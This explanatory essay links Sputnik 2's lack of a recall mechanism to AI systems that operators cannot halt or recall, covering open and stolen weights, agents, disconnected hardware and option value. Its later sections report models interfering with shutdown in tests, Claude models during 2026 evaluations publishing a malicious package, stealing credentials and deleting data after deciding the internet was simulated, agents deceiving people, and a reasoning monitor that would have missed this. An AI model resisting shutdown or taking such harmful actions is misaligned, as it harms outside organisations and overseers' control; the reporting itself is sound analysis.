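Even if an engineer had seen the temperature rising during the third orbit and understood it at once, changing anything on board would have required a command receiver, a radio on the satellite that accepts instructions from the ground. Sputnik 2 almost certainly had none. Korolev's note of 16 October lists two radio transmitters, telemetry equipment and radar reflectors, but no receiver. The Soviet scientists' later description does not mention one either.

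The timer is better evidence than these omissions. It was meant to save power by running Tral only over Soviet territory. With a command receiver, a ground station could have switched Tral on whenever the satellite came into view, and drift would not have mattered.

No one could reset the timer after launch, though the Soviet engineers could have worked out that same day that it did not match the length of the orbit. On 3 November, the day Sputnik 2 took off, an American intelligence summary, the National Security Archive's *Current Intelligence Bulletin*, already put the orbit at about an hour and 42 minutes.

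Even with a receiver on board, controllers on the ground could have done very little. The craft had no engine to bring it down and no way to turn itself away from the Sun. None of the descriptions mentions a spare cooling system. Switching off some of the electrical equipment might have slowed the heating slightly, but controllers would no longer have been able to monitor the dog. Any remedy had to be on board before launch, along with a way to trigger it, either by a signal from the ground or by a thermostat. Only a device to kill Laika painlessly could have helped her without cooling the cabin or landing it.

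### The dispute over euthanasia

Siddiqi describes a plan to put Laika to sleep with an automatic injection. Zak acknowledges reports of plans to euthanise her but finds that the satellite carried no hardware or other provision for it. Both accounts can be right if the doctors considered an injection and the builders left it out.

In another version of the story, Laika's food was poisoned. According to Lapenkova's interview, the official Soviet explanation for many years was that Laika had eaten poison meant to spare her a painful death during re-entry. The feeder already delivered a tray of food each day, so poisoning her would not have needed special equipment, and the absence of an injector would not by itself disprove this version. But the belt held twenty days of food and the batteries had enough power for about a week, so the poison would have had to be in an early tray rather than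 the last one.

Drew Ex Machina describes yet another plan, in which Laika would have suffocated after about seven days, and rejects the early stories of euthanasia. Zak's finding about the hardware, the most specific evidence, suggests that Sputnik 2's builders made no working arrangement for her death beyond letting the supplies run out. An injection or a poisoned meal timed for the end of a week would not have spared her the heat.

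### What the Soviet Union told the public

Until 7 November the Soviet bulletins gave the impression that Laika was alive. Soviet radio broadcast daily reports that she was well, according to Lapenkova. On 13 November *Pravda* reported that her condition had been satisfactory throughout, three days after Korolev and his colleagues had told the Central Committee about the 43-degree cabin and the missing vital signs. By then, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported, many people in Moscow believed that she had died around 10 November, and some suspected that a device had killed her painlessly.

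Outsiders had almost no way to check. In March 1958 the CIA produced a memorandum titled "SPUTNIK II, With or Without Dog?". According to RussianSpaceWeb, the agency's analysts believed the satellite had carried a live dog, but they could not confirm even that from their evidence.

The false account lasted for decades. Soviet scientists wrote in 1959 and 1960, in descriptions reproduced by Orbital Focus, that the heat regulation system had kept the temperature within fixed limits. Official publications let readers believe that Laika had lived for as long as a week. Gazenko's remark in 1993 contradicted this but did not include the cause or hour of her death. Malashenkov's paper provided the detailed correction in 2002, 45 years after the flight, and the letter followed in 2011. In 2017 some veterans of the launch still claimed that they had expected her to live for eight to ten days, but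 Smithsonian magazine points out that the batteries could not have lasted that long.

### How quickly a rescue would have had to work

If Sputnik 2 had carried a proven return capsule, the ground would probably still have had only a few hours to bring Laika back alive. The first recorded sign of serious heat came during the third orbit, and she probably died by the end of the fourth. Those two orbits together lasted just under three and a half hours, and a warning late in the third would have left less than two. In that time, a station would have had to receive the reading, someone to recognise the danger, and the ground to send a command while the craft was in range. The capsule would then have had to descend with the cabin still hot.

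A flight planned from the outset to last one or two orbits would have landed before the heat became severe. But the engineers wanted to observe an animal in orbit for days. Belka and Strelka, the first dogs the Soviet Union brought back from orbit, landed a day after their launch in August 1960. On that schedule, with the same cabin, Laika would have been dead for about seventeen hours or more when she reached the ground.

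## How later spacecraft were built to return, destroy themselves or fall out of orbit

In August 1960, 33 months after Laika's flight, the United States and the Soviet Union each brought a capsule back from orbit. By the end of that year, Soviet engineers had also used two safeguards in flight for a craft that failed to come down on command: an orbit low enough for the air to bring it down, and an explosive charge to destroy it. Regulators later made rules about silencing satellites and clearing dead ones out of orbit. These measures can fail in different ways, and only some of them need a working radio link to the craft.

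### Returning on command

A spacecraft can leave orbit by slowing down only slightly. Vostok, the spacecraft that Korolev's bureau was developing to carry a person, had an engine that produced 16 kilonewtons of thrust for 45 seconds, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Korabl-Sputnik 2*. That slows a 4.6-tonne craft by about 157 metres a second, or two per cent of its speed, which is enough to lower part of its orbit into thicker air, where drag does nearly all the braking.

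But if the craft is facing the wrong way when the engine fires, the burn can speed it up and send it higher. That happened to the first Vostok test craft in May 1960, when its pointing system, which used an infrared sensor, malfunctioned during braking. The craft had no heat shield and carried no passenger, so the failure ruined only the test.

A complete Vostok used solar and infrared sensors to find its direction and gas jets to turn. After braking, it dropped the module that held the engine, leaving a sphere 2.3 metres across. The sphere was covered in a heat shield that carried heat away as it wore off, and its off-centre weight kept it the right way round. At an altitude of about seven kilometres, an ejection seat threw out the passenger, or a container of animals on the test flights, to land under a separate parachute.

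The CIA and the US Air Force wanted to bring back film from the satellites in their secret spy programme, Corona, which they publicly called Discoverer. Kenneth Greer's history of the programme, declassified and published by the CIA (1995), describes a return in which almost every step had to be perfect. The rocket stage carrying the capsule faced backwards, tilted down by 60 degrees and released it. Small rockets set the capsule spinning to hold its direction, and a larger one slowed it. More rockets then reduced the spin, the heat shield came off, and a parachute opened so that an aircraft could catch it with a trailing hook. A one-second error in the timing of the release could move the landing point by five miles.

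The early Discoverer flights failed at different steps. A programming mistake released Discoverer 2's capsule too soon, and it came down near Spitsbergen in the Arctic instead of near Hawaii. On Discoverer 5 a spin rocket failed, so the braking rocket pushed the capsule into a higher orbit, where trackers found it months later. Discoverer 8's parachute did not open. The introduction to *Corona Star Catchers* (Mulcahy, 2012), a collection of interviews with the recovery crews, counts thirteen failures before the first success.

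Richard Bissell, who managed the programme for the CIA, complained that "you've got some telemetry and you never get it back". Developing a spacecraft that could return was harder because engineers had none to examine after a flight. They had to infer each fault from radio data, and if they were wrong, they found out when the next flight failed.

Discoverer 13 ended the run of failures on 11 August 1960. It carried diagnostic instruments instead of a camera, and jets of cold gas controlled its spin because the earlier spin rockets had tended to explode. The capsule splashed down about 330 miles north-west of Hawaii, beyond the reach of the aircraft waiting to catch it, and a navy helicopter pulled it from the water. Space.com's *On this day in space! Aug. 11, 1960* describes the capsule as the first human-made object recovered from orbit. Eight days later an Air Force crew caught Discoverer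 14's film capsule in mid-air. Even so, the CIA counted only 12 of the first 30 Corona missions, up to the end of 1962, as productive.

On the day of that catch, 19 August, the Soviet Union launched Belka and Strelka in a Vostok test craft. Engineers saw from telemetry that the infrared system was failing again, as it had in May. This time the controllers could respond, because the craft had a command receiver and a second pointing system that used the Sun. They chose the Sun-based system and had a station at Yeniseisk, in Siberia, send the landing command, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Belka and Strelka pioneer two-way trip to orbit*.

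The command only started an onboard timer. The engine fired later, over the Gulf of Guinea, where no Soviet station could have corrected a mistake, so the most dangerous part of the return relied on automatic equipment. The capsule landed 29 minutes after the engine fired, about ten kilometres from its target. Both dogs were in good condition, though 28 of the 40 mice on board had died.

### Falling back without an engine

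Vostok had only one braking engine because the weight limit left no room for a second. If it failed, the cosmonaut would be stuck in orbit, so Korolev asked for a backup. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Vostok prototype lost on reentry*, a ballistics specialist named Zubko found that the rocket could provide one without new equipment by putting Vostok into an orbit so low that the air would bring it down within ten days. The craft could keep its passenger alive for that long.

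The test craft launched on 1 December 1960 was the first to use such an orbit, which ranged from 187 to 265 kilometres. Belka and Strelka had stayed above 300 kilometres. Sputnik 2's lowest point was not much higher than the new craft's, but the satellite spent most of each orbit far above the denser air, so it took months to come down.

Falling back in this way requires no command and no engine. Sensors on Vostok would detect the heat of re-entry and release the capsule from the rest of the craft, so that step could also happen without help from the ground. But nobody could set the landing date in advance, and the craft could come down anywhere along a path that reached 65 degrees north and south, much of it over ocean. The life support also had to last until the landing. A backup that took days would not have saved Laika, whose cabin became lethal within hours.

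### The self-destruct charge

On 10 November 1960 Dmitriy Ustinov, chairman of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, asked the party's Central Committee for permission to launch two more Vostok test craft. Korolev, Keldysh and two others also signed the request, which the Wilson Center's archive has published as *Report from D. Ustinov et al on Preparations for Two Test Flights* (1960). They presented the low orbit as an emergency measure for "future manned flights". For the test flights, which would last a day, they promised that an automatic device would destroy the craft 60 hours after launch if the descent system failed. The party leadership approved the launches on 24 November.

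The two safeguards conflicted. If the engine failed, the low orbit might take ten days to bring the dogs down, but the charge would kill them after two and a half days. The signatories did not explain the charge's purpose. According to RussianSpaceWeb, all the unpiloted Vostoks carried such a charge to stop a secret capsule from landing outside the Soviet Union.

The first of the two craft carried the dogs Pchelka and Mushka. On 2 December, during its eighteenth orbit, the jets failed to turn it the right way for braking, so the engine did not slow it enough, leaving it on a shallow descent with an unpredictable landing point. Chertok, Korolev's deputy for flight control, remembered a ballistics expert plotting a descent that ended in eastern China. While the managers were still discussing what to do, the charge went off, and a station in the Soviet Far East reported that the craft's signals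 had suddenly stopped.

It had done so about a day after launch, before the 60 hours were up. Firing the braking engine also started a timer, and a sensor had to detect the deceleration of re-entry before it ran out. On the shallow path, that deceleration did not come soon enough. The device therefore seems to have had two triggers, one for a craft that never began its descent and another for a craft whose descent went wrong.

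The self-destruct charge worked as designed and killed both dogs. They might otherwise have landed alive, since a similar capsule survived an unplanned descent three weeks later. The Soviet press reported that the craft had come down on the wrong path and "ceased to exist", but did not mention the charge.

Officials at the mission's control centre were not immediately sure what had happened, so they asked the station that had reported the loss to confirm it. The station's commander had the data checked again. Two antennas at the launch range, 23 kilometres apart, seemed to be receiving signals from the craft after its destruction, but their operators eventually realised that the antennas were picking up each other's signals.

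On 22 December the charge failed to explode. The rocket's third stage broke down about seven minutes into the flight, and the capsule fell back into Siberia, some 3,000 kilometres from the launch site. RussianSpaceWeb's *Botched Vostok launch tests emergency landing* names the two dogs aboard as Kometa and Shutka, though another source names them as Zhemchuzhnaya and Zhulka. The heat of re-entry melted and fused a bundle of cables that had failed to detach from the capsule. The damage blocked the command to eject the dogs' container and, according to RussianSpaceWeb, prevented the charge from exploding four hours after landing.

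Korolev knew from the radio beacon that the capsule was in one piece, so the charge could not have exploded, but he could not tell whether it still might. He sent Fedor Vostokov, an engineer who knew the dogs' cabin, with an explosives expert from Leningrad. On 24 December the two men waded to the capsule through chest-deep snow, at 35 degrees below zero or colder. They pulled the container out, and the expert disconnected the charge. Another team then opened the container and found the dogs shivering but alive.

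Vostokov understood the charge as a precaution against a landing abroad. But if only a four-hour timer controlled it, it would have exploded in Siberia as well as in China. It did not protect the dogs, and it endangered their rescuers.

Like the Soviets, the Americans wanted to keep their capsules' secrets out of foreign hands, but they used a gentler method than a destructive charge. Corona capsules had a salt plug that dissolved in seawater without a signal from anyone. A capsule that landed in the sea floated for a while, then sank if nobody collected it before the plug dissolved, according to an account reproduced by History of Information.

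### Stopping transmissions

A satellite that keeps transmitting can interfere with other radio signals. Rule 22.1 of the Radio Regulations, a treaty administered by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), addresses this problem. As given in the ITU's *Space services*, it says that "space stations", which include any radio station in space, even an ordinary satellite, "shall be fitted with devices to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions". These devices must respond to a radio command from the ground whenever the regulations require a station to stop transmitting. Sputnik 2, which almost certainly had no command receiver, would have broken this rule.

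In January 2003 the ITU warned in a circular that builders might not be systematically including the shut-off the rule required in their designs. The rule's wording was the same then as in the edition that followed the ITU's 2015 conference.

The International Amateur Radio Union, whose members build and operate small satellites, goes further than the treaty. Its guidance treats it as good engineering practice for the shut-off to work independently of every other system on board (IARU, 2019). The Siberian landing shows why independence matters, because damage to one bundle of cables disabled both the dogs' ejection and the destruct charge.

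The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses commercial satellites in the United States. On 22 July 2026 it adopted a set of rules, Part 100, to replace all of Part 25 (FCC, 2026). The new text, in the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), requires a satellite to have a device that will definitely end its transmissions, such as a battery with a limited life, a timer or a ground command. Sputnik 2 could arguably have met this requirement, since its batteries ran out after a week. But the Radio Regulations also bind the United States, so an American satellite still needs to respond to a command.

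The difference between the two texts matters for more than radio interference. A ground command needs a working link to the craft, while a battery or timer can act after the link is lost. A command lets people choose the moment and take account of what has happened since launch, as the controllers did when they switched Belka and Strelka's craft to its solar sensors. But it is useless if the receiver has failed, and it may not be enough if another part of the craft fails. Pchelka and Mushka's craft received its landing command and fired its engine while pointing the wrong way.

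A safeguard that works without a link avoids the first of these problems, but it follows conditions set before launch. On 2 December the timer ran out while the managers were still talking, and Pchelka and Mushka were killed without a decision from anyone on the ground. An automatic device can also fail to act, as the charge in Siberia did, and the people who approach it may then not know whether it is still live.

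A command link creates a further risk because someone other than the operator might use it. The FCC's new rules require licensees to secure satellite commands against unauthorised access, a protection that isn't needed when shutdown relies only on a battery running down.

### Removing dead satellites

A satellite that has stopped transmitting can still collide with others. The recommended limit for leaving one in low Earth orbit, the region below 2,000 kilometres, used to be 25 years after the end of its mission. In September 2022 the FCC cut this to five years for the satellites it regulates, arguing that it was "no longer sustainable" to let them take decades to come down. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, announced in August 2024 that the rule was taking effect.

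Part 100 keeps the five-year limit for satellites that end their missions in low Earth orbit, or pass through it, and whose operators plan to let them fall back uncontrolled. Operators must dispose of them "as soon as practicable" and within five years. Sputnik 2, which fell within months, would have easily met that limit.

The 2026 order added an exception, "barring catastrophic failure of satellite components". The FCC calls this a slight edit, recognising that some satellites will fail too badly for proper disposal. The exception also brings the rule into line with the one for geostationary satellites. These satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, where there is practically no air to bring them down, so their operators have to move them out of the way while they still work.

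The exception matters most for operators who use high orbits and plan to lower their satellites at the end of the mission. That plan needs a working engine and usually a working link to the ground, and a satellite that fails suddenly may have neither. The new rules also require operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit to report twice a year how many they have removed from operation. The FCC says this count will include satellites that can no longer manoeuvre, so the reports should give some idea of how often such plans fail. An operator can avoid the problem by choosing a low enough orbit, because the air will slow the satellite even if it has failed.

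## AI systems that their operators cannot halt or recall

Whoever controls the servers behind a hosted AI model can switch it off. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, take its Fable and Mythos models offline, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They were running again two weeks later, Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic could stop and restart them because it had never released their weights. Operators can correct a hosted model just as easily. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, to flatter users. Within days the company began restoring the earlier version.

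Most of the strongest AI models run on servers that their operators control. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the index of model ability published by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, and both developers keep the weights of those models private. In tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit group, some models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. That is a good reason not to rely on a model's cooperation, but an operator does not need it to cut off the model's servers.

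An AI system can be hard to reach if its developer has published the weights, someone has stolen them, or the system runs on a machine that nobody can contact. Only published or stolen weights put working copies permanently beyond the developer's control. Even with a hosted model, an agent's actions can have effects that remain after it stops, and people can come to rely on a service so heavily that its owner hesitates to end it.

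### Open-weight release

Deleting the original of a published model only closes one place to get it, and anyone who kept a copy can open another.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into speech and can imitate a person's voice from a recording. On 5 September, the company announced that it had removed the text-to-speech code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). It gave no details. Microsoft also took down the weights of the larger version, VibeVoice-Large, though its page still links to a smaller one.

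By then a user called aoi-ot had uploaded a full copy of the 17.6-gigabyte VibeVoice-Large. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page that offers copies of the models, dates the upload to 4 September, a day before the removal. The order is uncertain because Microsoft may have taken the model down on the 4th and explained why on the 5th. AEmotion Studio now distributes the model from aoi-ot's copy, along with the missing code, which other volunteers had restored. Its software can also compress the model to fit on a smaller graphics card.

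Another page, still online in August 2026, duplicates aoi-ot's copy. It reproduces the original notice, in which Microsoft promised that if it heard of undesired behaviour it "will update this repository", but Microsoft cannot update a page that belongs to someone else. The notice also lists logging of users' requests as a safeguard, but Microsoft cannot log what people do with the model on their own computers. According to AEmotion Studio, the copies do retain two other safeguards, a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark in the audio.

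Changing the licence would not have helped much either. Microsoft had released VibeVoice-Large under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model. AEmotion Studio maintains that this licence still covers the copies. A developer can put stricter terms on its next version, but even if it could also withdraw permission for the old one, someone would have to find everyone with a copy and get them to delete it.

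The developer can therefore no longer halt, recall or correct the model, and can't rely much on it becoming unusable with age. Models can become awkward to use as the software around them changes. For example, one of the older speech-recognition models that AEmotion Studio distributes runs cleanly only with certain versions of a software library. But anyone who has the model can keep the old library too.

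How much harm came of the failed withdrawal is unclear, since Microsoft did not describe the misuse and the number of copies is unknown.

### What the best open models can do

The open-weight models available for download in October 2026 were well behind the best hosted models in general ability. On Artificial Analysis's index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both from Chinese companies, each scored 32. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and even Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights.

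The gap between the best downloadable model and the leading model depends on the task. They scored 28 and 46 per cent respectively on a test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, and 13 and 63 per cent on scientific research tasks.

Open models are closer to hosted ones in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open models with earlier hosted ones in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best hosted models from February. It also got as far as a hosted model from November 2025 in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no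 defenders, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

AISI also saw two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improve unusually sharply at hacking in April 2026. If the same gap held, open models would have matched them between August and November, though AISI warned that its results could not predict this. In August, Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, reported that in its own tests GLM-5.3 had beaten two newer hosted models at finding known security flaws and come just behind them at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the time, Z.ai was giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, but by late October Artificial Analysis listed GLM-5.3 among the models with released weights.

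### Benefits and added risk

Many companies and researchers think the benefits of open weights are worth the loss of control. In July 2026 the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones, set off a dispute in the United States over whether to restrict open weights. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and other companies signed Nvidia's letter defending them, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also lists Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

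The signatories argued that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without paying to train one, and prevent customers from becoming locked in to a single supplier. AISI adds that an organisation can run an open model without sending data to the developer, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

They also argued for open models on security grounds, saying that outsiders can examine an open model for faults, while a handful of closed models could fail in ways that only their owners would see. They said defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. That month, Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for the public, used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

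The signatories acknowledged that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they thought a ban was the wrong response.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign but also opposed a ban. He wrote that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, but that nobody can withdraw weights after release or easily monitor their use. He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

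Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an open model with. Defenders of open models often argue that only the added risk should count, meaning harm that people couldn't already do with search engines, ordinary hacking tools and other public models. They reason that if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model deprives other people of it without protecting anyone. Tom Uren made a version of this argument in June 2026 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, whose title refers to the debate over access to Anthropic's hacking-capable Mythos model.

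Evidence from real attacks gives this argument some support. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The NCSC said the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

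But the NCSC also said that the software made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. An attacker who can try many more targets is more dangerous, even using the same techniques. The centre did not report how many of the attacks relied on open models, so its findings cannot show how much risk those models added. Criminals also get hold of hosted models through resold access, but a hosted model's developer can close a reseller's account when it finds one.

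Added risk is the right measure for a single release, but it misses risk that builds up over many releases and harmful uses discovered later. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release would pass the test because the previous one had already raised the baseline, yet the total added risk after ten releases could be large. A hosted model and an open one would also get the same result if they offer the same help today. If someone discovers a harmful use next year, the developer of the hosted model can block it, but copies of the open model will still allow it.

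### Stolen weights

A developer whose model weights are stolen is in much the same position as one that has published them. It cannot halt, recall or correct the thief's copy, and the copy does not expire. For this reason, *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in the AI risk catalogue PromptRiskDB, treats released and leaked weights as the same problem.

A thief who keeps the weights secret may run only a few copies, which police could in principle seize. But unlike a company that publishes its weights, the developer may not know that anyone else has them, and it can't warn the public about a theft it hasn't noticed.

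Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked an older model from the French company Mistral. In both cases the weights leaked through people who had permission to have them. Judging by the public record, the theft of a leading developer's best model by hackers or a foreign government is still mainly a forecast.

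A rival can also copy much of a hosted model's ability without taking its weights, by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Amodei wrote that this could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models. Switching off the original does not affect models already distilled from it.

### Agents whose effects outlast them

A developer can have full control over an agent and still be unable to undo what it did. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside partner, were connected to the internet by mistake. Each run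 lasted 10 to 34 hours, and no person stepped in.

One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One was a security company's scanner. The package stole the company's login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into one of the company's databases.

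PyPI's security system removed the package automatically, but the 15 systems had already run it, so the removal protected only people who had not yet downloaded it. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names matched. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic could have halted the models at any time, but nobody was watching the runs closely enough to know that it should. The company began reviewing old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found three incidents on 24 July, the earliest from April. It did not find a fourth, from January, until August. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. By then the runs had long since ended, so a halt would have achieved nothing,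 and the organisations still had to repair the damage.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Giving the model a way to stop might have prevented some of the harm, though Anthropic has not yet examined this case as closely as the others.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after further investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models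 did so about 30 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to apply elsewhere because the recreation really was a simulation.

Better monitoring might have stopped the attacks before they did damage. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But a different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

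The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. The company found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did, but it was judging its own models and has asked METR, an independent testing organisation, to investigate.

AISI had a similar incident that summer. It had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off their developers' filters for 122 test runs with seven models. According to UKTN (2026), agents tried to attack software that other programs depend on, deceive real people and plant malicious code, and some worked with other agents.

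Harm that outlasts an agent has therefore already happened. An agent that kept itself running outside its developer's control would be much more serious. Researchers have found that, in tests, models can copy themselves to other machines, but Anthropic reported that Claude had not done so in the three incidents the company disclosed in July. If a hosted model copied its weights to an outsider's computer, its developer would face the same difficulties as if the weights had been stolen.

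### Systems on disconnected hardware

A model on a laptop works just as well with the internet off. Google sells a version of its hosted Gemini models that runs on a customer's own machines with no outside connection, which suits governments with secret data. Google cannot send commands to that system, but the customer can halt it, and someone in the building can cut its power.

Moving machines are harder to stop. In the war in Ukraine, some drones use image recognition to steer towards a target after jamming has cut their radio link. The operator can then no longer halt or correct the drone. Its flight ends within minutes, when it hits something or runs out of power, but it may still harm people below.

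AI computers in orbit look like the closest parallel to Sputnik 2. In May 2025 China launched twelve satellites with AI models on board, the first part of a planned computing network. That November the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip, which it later used to run Google's open-weight model Gemma. Technicians cannot reach either system to unplug it.

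However, the operator of a satellite with a working command link can still control the AI system on board by stopping the program, sending up new weights or cutting power to the chip. In that respect the satellite resembles a hosted model in a distant data centre more than it resembles Sputnik 2.

If the link fails, the operator can no longer halt or correct the model on board. If the satellite cannot transmit, the model may keep computing as long as the solar panels supply power, but nobody receives its answers. If only the receiver has failed, the satellite might keep sending results that no one can stop. The shut-off devices that radio regulators require would end the transmissions if they still work, but the model might continue computing.

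An AI computer in orbit that its operators cannot shut down will still stop working eventually. In a low orbit, drag from the air will bring the satellite down, while in a high one the electronics will probably fail first. Such a loss of control is only a forecast for now, and its consequences would depend on what the computer could do. Shutting down the computer would not recall Gemma, because people on the ground have copies of it.

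### Services that people depend on

Operators can shut down some AI systems but may face strong objections from users when they do. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, with no real warning. Many complained. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had grown attached to it and described the change as losing a friend. A day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and it was back within days. Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

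OpenAI still had the technical ability to halt GPT-4o, correct it or recall it from ChatGPT, and had just recalled it. It reversed that decision when customers objected, because they might cancel their subscriptions.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which for a service of ChatGPT's size could mean hundreds of thousands of people. People protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The recall was not complete, because OpenAI left GPT-4o available for the time being to companies that used it in their own software.

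The two weeks' notice probably mattered less than the six months in which most users had moved to newer models. Dependence can fade if people have an alternative and time to adopt it. But a developer may not have six months if it discovers a serious danger, and the users most attached to a model may be the ones it harms. In 2025, families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to their relatives' suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

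OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o to simplify its product, so the episode does not show how the company would act in an emergency. The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is better evidence that a heavily used model can go offline quickly. Transformer criticised the order as arbitrary and noted the disruption and uncertainty for customers everywhere. A working shutdown mechanism can also be used for bad reasons, or by someone other than the developer.

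Customers who have been through such a shutdown have good reason to prefer open weights. AISI lists among the benefits of open models that they give customers a dependable base "that providers can't change or deprecate". A hospital using an open model is therefore protected from losing it overnight, but the developer also can't withdraw the model if it is dangerous.

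## Deadlines and decisions that cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the option to withdraw the model later. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value such options, mostly while thinking about wild land and forests. Their reasoning shows when delaying a release is worthwhile, and it helps in judging whether AI companies' tight schedules are to blame for systems that nobody can recall.

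### Why an irreversible choice needs a stronger case

The usual rule is to go ahead with a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a project nobody can undo should have to offer more than a bare surplus of benefits over costs. They considered wild land that someone might develop. Developing it this year gives up the chance to decide next year, when the owner will know more about what the wilderness is worth.

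Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. This holds even for planners who are neutral about risk, meaning that they would accept a gamble as readily as a sure sum equal to its average. The reason is that a planner who has felled the forest can no longer use new information to decide whether to keep it.

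Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. According to the OECD, it arises when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and a delay gives people a chance to learn. If any of these conditions is missing, option value is not a reason to wait. For example, a developer who will know no more next year than today gains no option value from delaying a release by a year, even if the release is irreversible and its outcome is uncertain.

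### A worked example

Suppose an AI system yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that makes it do 150 units of harm in the second period instead. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare the developer's choices.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no recall | 10 + 9 − 15 | 4 |
| Release now, with a recall that always works in time | 10 + 9 | 19 |
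| Release now, with recall, but monitoring catches only half the bad cases | 10 + 9 − 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Wait one period, and learn whether the system is faulty | 0 + 9 | 9 |
| Wait one period, and learn nothing | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The 9 is a nine-in-ten chance of 10 units of benefit in the second period, and the 15 is a one-in-ten chance of 150 units of harm. An irrevocable release has an expected value of 4, so it passes the ordinary test. A recall that always works in time removes the 15, although the developer would use it only one time in ten. Even if monitoring misses half the faulty systems, a release that can be recalled has nearly three times the expected value of an irrevocable one.

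A developer that waits loses the first period's 10 units. If waiting would reveal any fault, the developer can release the system only if it is sound, for an expected value of 9, compared with 4 from releasing at the start. If waiting would reveal nothing, releasing in the second period has an expected value of 9 − 15, or −6, so the developer should not release the system at all then and would have done better to release it at the start.

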